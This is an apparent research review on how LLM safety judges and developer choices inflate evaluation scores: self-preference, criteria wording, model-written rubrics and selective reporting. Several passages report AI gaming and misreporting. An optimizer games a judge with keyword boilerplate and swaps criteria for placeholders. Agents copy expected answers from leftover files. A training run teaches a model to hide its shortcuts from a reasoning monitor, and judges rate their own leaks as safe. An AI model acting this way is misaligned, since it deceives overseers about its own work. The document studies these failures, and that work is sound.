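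In another test, the researchers planted comments in a project's files that asked for insecure code, and kept only the patches that complied. In one version, judges were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

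Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating code for harm, and found no consistent change in the bias.

Where the work appeared in the conversation mattered most when the judge had produced it. When researchers placed another model's patches in the judge's turn, AUROC remained at 0.99. A developer that tests a self-checking agent on stored patches from another model could therefore measure 0.99 and then deploy an agent that scores 0.89. The coding result did not always hold in tests where models operated a computer, because some judges became more lenient even towards actions they had not generated.

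### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also had judges rate a patch in a new conversation, attributing it to the judge, to another model, or to no one. The attribution usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

By contrast, Chae, Kim and colleagues found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) that such labels clearly shift scores. They had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences and then rate the selections. Since the models wrote none of the sentences, no judge could favour its own writing style.

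Without labels, some judges rated their own selections higher and others rated them lower. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With those two included, a bias of 0.18 points on the seven-point scale remained. But when the researchers analysed all ten judges again and let the bias vary by judge, they found no significant preference.

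The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Those labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of their true source.

This looks like a contradiction of Khullar and colleagues' result, but most of it disappears when we express the changes as shares of the scale:

| Test | What changed | Effect | Share of the scale |
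|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story elements | "Your own" instead of "another language model" | +0.43 points | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | The same | +0.20 points overall | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues, insecure code | Stated author | Usually under 0.5 points | Under 5% |
| Ansari and colleagues, medical answers | Real names of all authors shown | Bias fell by 0.09 positions | −1% |

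Labels have a modest effect in all four tests. The effect may be largest for story elements because they have no correct answer, which leaves the judge little else to base a score on. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "your own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

Much of the label effect comes from lower scores for work labelled as another model's. Across the ten judges of story elements, the "your own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 points compared with no label, while "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. A safety evaluation that tells the judge the chatbot is another language model might therefore be slightly stricter than one that doesn't mention the author.

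Ansari and colleagues' result differs in direction as well as size, as showing judges the names of the models that wrote the answers slightly reduced self-preference. A name is a different kind of label, because a judge can use it to identify its own answer only if the judge knows its own name. Names also introduce the reputations of the other models on the list. Still, more than 90% of the bias in their study was present whether or not the judges saw names.

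### Familiarity, position or loyalty?

Telling judges which work is their own does not greatly increase their bias towards it, as it should if the bias came from loyalty. A loyal judge might recognise its own work without a label, and Pombal and colleagues did find more self-preference in judges that were better at recognising their own work. But the features that allow a judge to recognise its own writing could also lead it to rate that writing highly, without any loyalty.

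One such feature is how predictable the text is to the judge. Awuni and colleagues measured this by having each judge calculate the probability of every successive piece of an answer. The typical probability was about 50% for text from the judge's own family and 25% for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference shrank the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias, because related models may also share opinions and errors. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition than to predictability.

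Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity does not explain self-preference, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices and yet did not favour its own selections. However, the judges were familiar only with the choices, not with the wording. All the selections came from the same 200 ready-made sentences, in shuffled order, so a judge's own selection would have been hardly more predictable to it, word by word, than any other. This result is what we would expect if judges reward familiar wording.

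A judge rates the same patch differently when it moves to another turn, and familiarity can't explain this because the words are identical. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an answer works like a commitment. Developers train models to behave as coherent agents, so a model that has just done something may be less likely to call it dangerous. This would also explain why telling the judge who wrote the patch has so little effect, since that doesn't make the verdict a continuation of the judge's own behaviour. But it doesn't explain why another model's patch in the same position had no such effect. The judge may be responding to some sign in the text that the patch isn't its own.

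The evidence so far suggests that familiar wording, shared errors and shared taste cause most of the bias when a judge reads an answer in a new conversation, and that when a judge checks its own actions, their position in the conversation adds further bias. Loyalty isn't needed to explain either bias, although the label experiments show that supposed authorship also has a small influence. The situation in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* was different because the graders knew that a low score would shut another model down.

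## Who writes the grading criteria, and how their wording moves the verdict

A judge that favours its own work misapplies the standard. But a developer can also get a better score by changing the standard, and then even a judge that applies it perfectly will report that score.

### Three ways to a better score

Suppose that 25 of the phishing chatbot's 1,000 answers contain a message that someone could send with little editing. With a pass mark of 2%, the chatbot should fail. It could pass with the same answers in three ways:

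- The judge reads the criteria leniently. It misses 8 of the 25 answers and reports a failure rate of 1.7%.
- The developer makes the criteria easier, so that they cover only messages that someone could send without any editing. Sixteen answers contain one, the judge finds all 16, and the failure rate is 1.6%.
- The developer relaxes the pass mark to 3%. The judge correctly reports 2.5%.

A comparison with human labels will reveal a judge that reads the criteria too leniently, but it won't reveal criteria that are too easy, which are not the judge's fault. People who apply those criteria will flag the same 16 answers as the judge, so its detection rate will look like 100%. To discover the problem, an outsider has to read the criteria or mark the answers by different ones.

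*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how leniently a judge reads the criteria separately from what the criteria leave out. The researchers trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it whenever a judge decided that an answer met a criterion. A panel of three stronger judges then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

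When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later on. The model was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The commonest error, about a third of the total, was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. (These criteria described merits. If a criterion describes a fault, the same carelessness would cause false alarms.)

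Using a stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the criteria, though. After a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges that used the criteria preferred its answers to the original model's, while judges without the criteria preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. Training optimizes a model's answers to meet the criteria, so the two sets of judges would probably disagree less about a model that had never trained on them.

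### People who help to set their own standard

Employees who work to targets often help to set them. A sales manager who expects to sell 100 units may propose a target of 90, so that she beats it in a normal year and may still meet it in a bad one. Accountants call the difference budgetary slack. Her employer can count her sales exactly and still overrate her, because the error is in the target. To detect it, the employer would have to know how much she could have sold, which she usually knows better than the employer does.

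Executives may have another way to get a higher score if their board can decide after the results are in which performance measures matter most. Suppose a company's accounting return was 12% and its share return was 4%. The chief executive scores 8 if the board weights the two equally, and 10 if it puts three quarters of the weight on the accounting return.

Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011), in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?*, used US data to estimate how much extra weight powerful chief executives' pay gave to whichever performance measure had turned out better. They concluded that this rigging accounted for at least 10% of the link between pay and performance. In a 2010 summary of the paper, they blame opaque contracts and the executives' superior information.

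Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, objected that almost all firms change these contracts afterwards, and that a board acting in the firm's interest might also change them. After Wan accounted for this general tendency, the extra shift for powerful chief executives fell by 55% and was no longer statistically significant.

Morse, Nanda and Seru (2014), in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs*, replied that sensible recontracting cannot explain why such shifts came with a loss in firm value. They also argued that Wan's way of standardising the measures made accounting returns 14 percentage points higher than share returns, which made switches rare and left the results driven by a few outliers. They accepted that their original paper could have compared firms more extensively, and added new evidence from such comparisons.

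The dispute is mainly about which executives benefit and why. Even Wan, in objecting, assumes that firms commonly change the terms once the results are in. This matters for safety evaluation because a developer that writes its own criteria could do the same without having to persuade a board.

### Strict and lenient criteria

Safety judges follow their criteria so closely that the choice of criteria largely determines their verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges on records of AI agents' actions, asking whether each agent's behaviour was safe under a written policy. The policy had a strict and a lenient version. Both covered the same risks, but the strict one used phrases such as "any violation" and the lenient one used phrases such as "clear and significant violations".

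Weng and colleagues also tested rewordings that should not change the verdict: different sentence structure, synonyms, and moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the meaning in six respects, including which exceptions applied and which verdict was the default. Because judges sometimes give different verdicts even when the policy is unchanged, they ran each judge three times on the identical policy and subtracted the changes that occurred on reruns.

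| Judge | Verdicts changed by switching from strict to lenient | Extra changes from equivalent rewording, average | Extra changes from moving exceptions | Changes on an identical rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 0.7% |

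Each judge assessed 200 records under both the strict and the lenient policy. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe under the strict policy to safe under the lenient one. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the failure rate fell by 70.5 percentage points on the same records. By comparison, the stakes statements in Gupta and colleagues' experiment lowered failure rates by about 1.6 points on average.

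The change might be much smaller on an ordinary test set. Weng and colleagues drew half of their main sample from records that people had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards, but such records make up only about 10% of the collection. If half of the 200 records were also of this kind, all of Claude Haiku 4.5's changes could have been on them, and it might change only about 6% of its verdicts on a representative sample. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 would change at least 47% of its verdicts, because at least 41 of its 141 changes must have been on records that people labelled the same way under both standards.

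Most of these changes are correct, since a judge that returned the same verdicts under both policies would be ignoring its instructions. The developer who chooses the lenient policy is responsible for the lower failure rate.

### Wording that should not matter

Equivalent rewording had a real but much smaller effect on three of the four smaller judges, and none on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest. Moving the exceptions usually had the most effect, but the largest single effect came from changing only the sentence structure, which led Gemini 3 Flash to change an extra 10.4% of verdicts.

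In Weng and colleagues' results, switching the criteria from strict to lenient changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording them without changing their meaning. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that judges respond about equally to meaningful and meaningless changes. The conclusion fits changes to single phrases better. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" changed at most an extra 6.1% of verdicts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed fewer verdicts after that replacement than on a rerun. Softening one phrase may therefore help a developer no more than moving a paragraph would.

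They also report that between 18% and 43% of all changes were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewording. Some of this is ordinary randomness, since the figure was 31% even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewording did not affect.

Irrelevant additions to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, changed 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The stakes-statement experiment had no placebo, so official-sounding text alone might have produced the leniency there. That is less likely if such text tends to make judges stricter, but the two experiments used different judges and put the text in different places.

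A judge that is steady under one policy may not be steady under another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the main policy but the most affected under a second one.

The numbering and order of the scores can also affect the verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to the score levels but left the descriptions unchanged. None of the 35 combinations of judge and test set agreed better with the original scores after this change than on a simple rerun, and every judge was affected to some degree. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of the score options changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41% of prompts. These effects add noise, but they inflate scores only if they favour the upper end of the scale, or if the developer tries several versions and keeps the one that gives the highest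 scores.

### How much detail the judge gets

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, kept the standard fixed and varied how fully they explained it. They combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judge designs. Given the official answers, each judge marked the same 600 responses to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect. The basic prompt gave a minimal instruction, while the most detailed one added principles, a step-by-step procedure and a larger set of examples.

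The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. The prompt had little effect on their accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with the basic prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one, and it fell for nine of the ten models.

These percentages are shares of errors, not of all verdicts, so the effect on a score is much smaller. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With the basic prompt, about 17 of them would be wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections, which makes the rated model's score about 2.2 percentage points too high. With the most detailed prompt, the judges are not noticeably more accurate, but the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the score is only 0.2 points too high.

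The true inflation could be greater, because for 553 of the 600 answers Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted as true the verdict shared by at least 90% of the judges. An answer that nearly all the judges wrongly accepted therefore counted as correct. Averaging the ratings of lenient colleagues has the same weakness.

The choice of judge model affected the verdicts even more than the prompt did. On answers where a few judges disagreed with the rest, GPT-5.5's errors were all wrong rejections, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrong acceptances. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, so Flash's leniency may partly reflect a preference for its own model family. Lower reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

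In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judges regrade the same answers to 12 Taiwanese exam questions with parts of the marking guide missing. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, average scores rose by only 1.6% of full marks. This is close to the two-point rise in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, where the judges also had the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer as well, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the gaps between answers typically shrank to about two thirds of their former size.

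Safety judges seldom have an official answer to compare with, because a chatbot can respond safely to a request for a phishing email in many ways. They are probably more like Lin's judges who had no official answer, and more dependent on careful criteria.

But clearer criteria don't guarantee accurate verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting criteria without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with people. A developer who reports that three judges agree has shown that the criteria are easy to apply consistently, but those criteria could still leave out the worst failures.

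### Criteria written by a model

Writing separate criteria for thousands of prompts takes people a long time, so evaluators sometimes have a language model do it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses one such procedure as a baseline. The model reads only the prompt, works out what the task requires, sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven yes-or-no questions. The same model then uses these questions to judge the answers. *DR Tulu* (2025) explains that a model working from memory can write criteria only about what it already knows. The study instead lets the model search for information and updates the criteria during training.

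Whoever writes the criteria partly determines the verdicts before any model has answered. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a classifier that was given only the criterion, not the answer, and still predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. Some criteria may simply be easier to meet than others, in which case the writer still influences the verdicts by choosing among them.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written grading criteria with those of human experts. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer, and the experts wrote their criteria from the prompt alone. Seven model judges picked the preferred answer 47 to 60% of the time with their own criteria, and 73 to 85% of the time with the experts'.

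Depending on the judge and the method, judges picked the better answer in 25 to 39% of the safety pairs with model-written criteria and 89 to 95% with the experts' criteria. Guessing would give 50%, so judges using model-written criteria usually picked the worse answer. But the two judges without any criteria also scored only about 33% on these pairs, so the model-written criteria seem to have left an existing error uncorrected. There were only about 80 safety pairs, and Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs for the whole collection, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident. A typical set of answers would produce a smaller gap between the two kinds of criteria.

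The model-written criteria were long but incomplete. The best of five methods covered 54% of the experts' criteria, and with every method more than half of the model's criteria matched none of the experts'. In one example, a user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' criteria rewarded asking for the rate, but the model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so under them an answer that assumed 3% won.

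When models wrote grading criteria for safety prompts, they often left out the need to refuse. A judge using a checklist of everything a complete phishing email should contain would fail a refusal and pass a harmful answer. A developer that applies one human-written definition of harm to every answer avoids this particular problem.

Models may be able to think of the missing criteria. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) had models write criteria for legal work and found that choosing the right ones from a large pool was a greater obstacle than generating them. A person could therefore improve a model's criteria by choosing among its suggestions.

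### Does a model write criteria that suit itself?

A model that overlooks a requirement when it answers a prompt may overlook it again when it writes the criteria. Its own answers would then lose no marks for the omission, while a model that makes different mistakes would still lose marks for them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) offers some indirect support for this idea. It reports that a study called GER-Eval found model-written criteria to be consistent within one model but considerably different between models. *RubricBench* shows that models omit criteria people care about, but not that these omissions match the models' own typical failures.

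The closest experiment varied who wrote the test prompts instead of who wrote the criteria. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little data for training AI, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated all the texts into English. When an independent program's scores were used to rank the three models, each placed 0.09 to 0.24 ranks higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 ranks, and each model ranked itself first.

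Much of this advantage probably came from the models' weak command of these languages. Gemini produced badly repetitive text 22% of the time, and models translated their own repetitive text better than other models did. With chat prompts in English and Korean, the advantage almost disappeared for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 kept an advantage of about 0.2 places. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models can benefit from questions and answer keys they wrote themselves. These results suggest that writing the prompts for a safety evaluation in English gives a model a small advantage at most, but they don't measure the effect of writing the criteria.

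Criteria can also change once their author has seen some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift, and found that people adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed it in a language model as well as in people. Drift can improve the criteria, as when a teacher notices an unexpected mistake and adds it to the marking guide. But a developer that reads hundreds of its own chatbot's answers may come to see a common fault as normal and stop counting it.

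No published study appears to have crossed the author of the criteria, the rated model and the judge. Such a test could use four models from different families. Each would write criteria for the same prompts without seeing any answers, answer the prompts, and judge every answer under every set of criteria, which gives 64 combinations. For a model A, the quantity of interest is

own-criteria advantage = (A's score under A's criteria − A's score under others' criteria) − (others' score under A's criteria − others' score under others' criteria)

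Suppose model A passes 97% of the time under its own criteria and 93% under the others', while the other models pass 94% of the time under A's criteria and 92% under their own and one another's. A's criteria raise the other models' pass rate by 2 points and A's by 4, so 2 points of A's gain are specific to A. The calculation should leave out A's verdicts as a judge, because Pombal and colleagues found that judges favour their own output even when the criteria are objective.

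The experimenter would also need human labels for the answers. If A's criteria favour A, the scores alone can't show whether the advantage is unfair or comes from correcting a mistake in the other models' criteria. The labels would also show which harmful answers pass under each set of criteria. If A's failures pass under A's criteria more often than equally serious failures by other models, A has written criteria that omit its own weaknesses.

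To test for drift, each model would revise its criteria after reading either its own answers or another model's. The revised criteria would then apply to new answers, so that nobody could tailor them to particular mistakes. If reading its own answers raises a model's later scores more than reading another model's does, without a matching improvement in accuracy against the human labels, drift has inflated its score.

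## What developers gain from high safety scores

A developer may choose easy criteria, or a judge from its own model family, without meaning to help itself, but it still benefits if the score is high. If the phishing chatbot fails its test, the developer has to retrain it or add safeguards. In the meantime, the developer earns nothing from the chatbot, and competitors may release theirs first.

A good score also reassures customers and investors. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported in early November that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was planning what could be the largest share offering ever. They also noted that most information about AI's risks comes from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. A good score also helps developers comply with laws that require evidence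 about risk, as Ulurmak and Kurban suggest the EU's AI Act does.

The developer also has reasons to want an accurate score, since an unsafe product can bring lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. Whether these risks outweigh the gains from a high score depends on who pays for the damage. Suppose failing the test would cost the developer $60 million in delays, and passing wrongly would raise the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. An incident would cost the developer $1 billion and do $10 billion of damage to other people. A wrong pass then saves the developer $60 million and adds an expected loss of $10 million, for a net gain of $50 million, while the expected loss to everyone else is $100 million. The developer would lose money from a wrong pass only if the law made it pay for more than half of the damage to others.

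The temptation is greatest after a narrow failure, when a few extra points would be enough to pass.

Staff who care about accuracy may resist inflating scores. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, and the changelog records that the company corrected wrong evaluation numbers in September. A company concerned only with appearances would have had little reason to publicise the mistake unless it expected outsiders to find it.

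### Choosing among honest judges

Scores can be inflated even if no judge is biased. Suppose a developer could evaluate its model in ten equally defensible ways, with different judges, instructions and wordings of the criteria. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, the ten scores vary independently around the true value, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer reports only the highest, it will overstate the model's safety by about 3.1 points on average.

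Suppose the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single score then has a 93.3% chance of being less than 3 points too high. The chance that all ten are less than 3 points too high is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half, so the highest of the ten will be at least 3 points too high about half the time. On average, it will be 1.54 standard deviations too high, or about 3.1 points.

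The table shows what this does for a model whose true score is 2 points below the pass mark.

| Set-ups tried | Average inflation of the best score (points) | Chance that at least one set-up gives a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 29% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 58% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 82% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 97% |

A standard deviation of 2 points is plausible, since *Behind Aggregate Scores* found that changing the judge alone moved overall scores by up to four points. A team can also get this result unintentionally if it adjusts the criteria after each failure and stops as soon as the model passes.

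Checking only the disappointing results has a similar effect. Suppose a quarter of evaluations contain a software error that adds 4 points and another quarter contain one that subtracts 4. A team that investigates only low scores will fix the errors that subtract points and miss the ones that add them, so its scores will be 1 point too high on average.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes scoring errors in both directions. Wahi ran automated systems for work on contracts, compliance documents and code quality. In these systems, one language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions and kept the version that scored best. In one case, the optimizer changed an agent's output to a format the scoring program could not handle, so correct answers could score 0% and the system would immediately undo the change.

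The other error improved the score. During an attempt to make a judge of code quality agree better with people, the optimizer replaced all the judge's criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the scoring program entered 3 out of 5 for every rating without reporting a problem. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores (0.92 points off on average, instead of 0.96), so the system selected the broken version as the best. Only a human check revealed the error.

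If the developer commits to one set-up before seeing any scores, the selection effect disappears. The score may still be 2 points off, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Publishing the average of all ten scores would also remove the bias and reduce the typical error to about 0.6 points. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend something close to the first solution, with the number of attempts set in advance and the versions locked.

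Committing to a set-up in advance works only if the developer doesn't already know which one is lenient. Suppose half of the variance between the ten set-ups comes from lasting differences in leniency and half from luck with a particular set of outputs. A team that tried all ten on its previous model could commit to the one that gave the highest score, and that set-up would still score the next model about 1.5 points too high. An outsider who saw only the commitment would see nothing wrong.

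Selection can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Wahi tuned the judge of code quality on 15 software projects until its score exactly matched the reference score on 12 of them (80%). With the same instructions, the judge matched on only 28 of all 54 projects (52%). If the 54 include the original 15, it matched on 16 of the other 39.

Wahi attributes the drop to tuning on too few cases, but part of it may come from a change in the source of the reference scores. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the projects, and a language model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39. If the judge was tuned on the engineers' 15, then on the other projects it was compared with the model's labels instead of the engineers' scores.

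### Training the model against its judge

Choosing a favourable judge doesn't change the rated model's answers, but a developer can also train the model on the judge's verdicts, which does. Staff adapt to their raters in a similar way. A salesperson whose manager counts phone calls learns to make many short ones, and an employee who notices what impresses the boss learns to provide it. Psychologists call this impression management.

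Training a model against a judge is harmless to the extent that the judge is right. But a bad answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a good one, and it may be easier to produce. The model can therefore learn to give more of these answers, which lowers the judge's detection rate even though the judge has not changed. This happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge.

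In one of Wahi's systems, an agent had to identify faulty contract clauses and explain what was wrong with them, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer found that certain keywords made the judge more likely to pass an explanation. It instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

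The size of that jump is uncertain. Most of the test sets that Wahi scored this way had fewer than 20 cases, and no set that small can produce both percentages (23.1% fits 3 of 13 cases, and 80.0% fits 8 of 10 or 12 of 15). The two rates therefore probably cover different numbers of cases, and a single case changes either rate by several percentage points.

An optimizer will also fit an agent to errors in the answer key. Wahi's software had mislabelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses, so an agent that correctly reported the omission lost marks. To raise the score, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which made the agent worse at its job. In a one-off evaluation, the mislabelled agreement would have produced only one wrong mark.

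A score can be badly inflated even when the judge makes no mistake. In some early tests, agents found the expected answers in files left over from previous runs and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. A person marking the copied answers would have passed them too. The cheating came to light because the agents reproduced a mistake in one expected answer that no honest analysis would have made.

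None of these were safety evaluations, and Wahi changed the models' instructions instead of training them. Google has reported a similar problem in training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run in which Google penalised a model for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

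Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

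If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their typical features, these figures imply the following changes for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it openly mentioned fell by only about 10%. So the 61% drop in telltale words seems to come mostly from the model using fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut.

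Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning and catches every shortcut mentioned there but no others. It would report a 10% improvement while shortcuts became 26% more common. Similarly, an employee who gets into trouble for admitting to cutting corners may stop admitting it but keep cutting them.

In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the earlier run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made shortcuts more common, because models often learn to take them in ordinary training. The run was also small and was not used in any released model. Dragan and Popa cite it to explain why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

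An improvement in measured behaviour is most convincing when the measurement is based on what a model did. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Training can stop a model from talking about cheating without stopping it from cheating, so a test for cheating should look for evidence such as altered files or copied answers.

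Knowing which part of the training produced an improvement would also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring how much different training pressures make a trait more common. A developer might use it to estimate how much of a rise in safety scores came from answers that the judge wrongly rewarded.

### Developers that set their own standards

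Several developers have decided whether a safety standard applied to them, changed the standard, or used their own models to evaluate themselves. All of them stood to gain from the outcome, so they had a conflict of interest. Showing that a score was inflated requires comparing it with a better measurement of the same thing, and such comparisons are rare.

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised such disclosures at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google DeepMind replied that the model had undergone testing before release. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

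OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. But Fortune observed that the company was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. Both statements can be true, so whether a model gets a safety report can depend on who defines "frontier".

Leaving out reports with low scores can raise the published average even if no individual score is inflated. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and developers published only the better half of their results, the published average would be about 1.6 points above the average of all scores. Google's late card and OpenAI's missing report are not evidence that the unpublished results were bad.

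Developers also decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need stricter rules. Anthropic (2025) judged that Claude Opus 4 had not reached the company's own threshold for the ability to automate AI research, so its policy did not require a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work. Anthropic wrote one anyway, as a trial, and published it with reviews by an internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

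Some companies have loosened their rules after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

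Critics object that a promise that companies can drop because of competition will fail when it matters most. The companies may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. A looser rule doesn't mean that anyone has rated a model too highly, but it makes comparisons over time misleading, because a model that passes today might have failed under the earlier rule.

A developer can also leave a goal out of its published plans. Cheng noted in November 2026 that Anthropic's public safety roadmap, which lists some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment (making models reliably act as intended). Anthropic can work on alignment without listing a goal for it, but outsiders then cannot check whether it has fallen short.

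A limit shared by several companies would be harder for any one of them to change, but companies could still exploit a badly chosen measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would stop at an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. The limit would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

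Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company close to the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, and get a more capable model with the same pretraining loss. Both men work for companies that the limit would restrict, so each has an interest in how it is defined. Kaplan's objection still holds, because pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage.

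### Claude's estimate of Claude's work

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude assessed how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge then assigned a level of automation.

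Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that publishing such figures lets the public and governments see how fast AI is taking over its own development. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to monitor them.

Claude was rating its own contribution, so self-preference could have raised the figure. Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, but it is less clear whether it would have wanted a high or a low figure. A high share might impress investors, but it might also alarm regulators, and it supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive for the industry to slow down.

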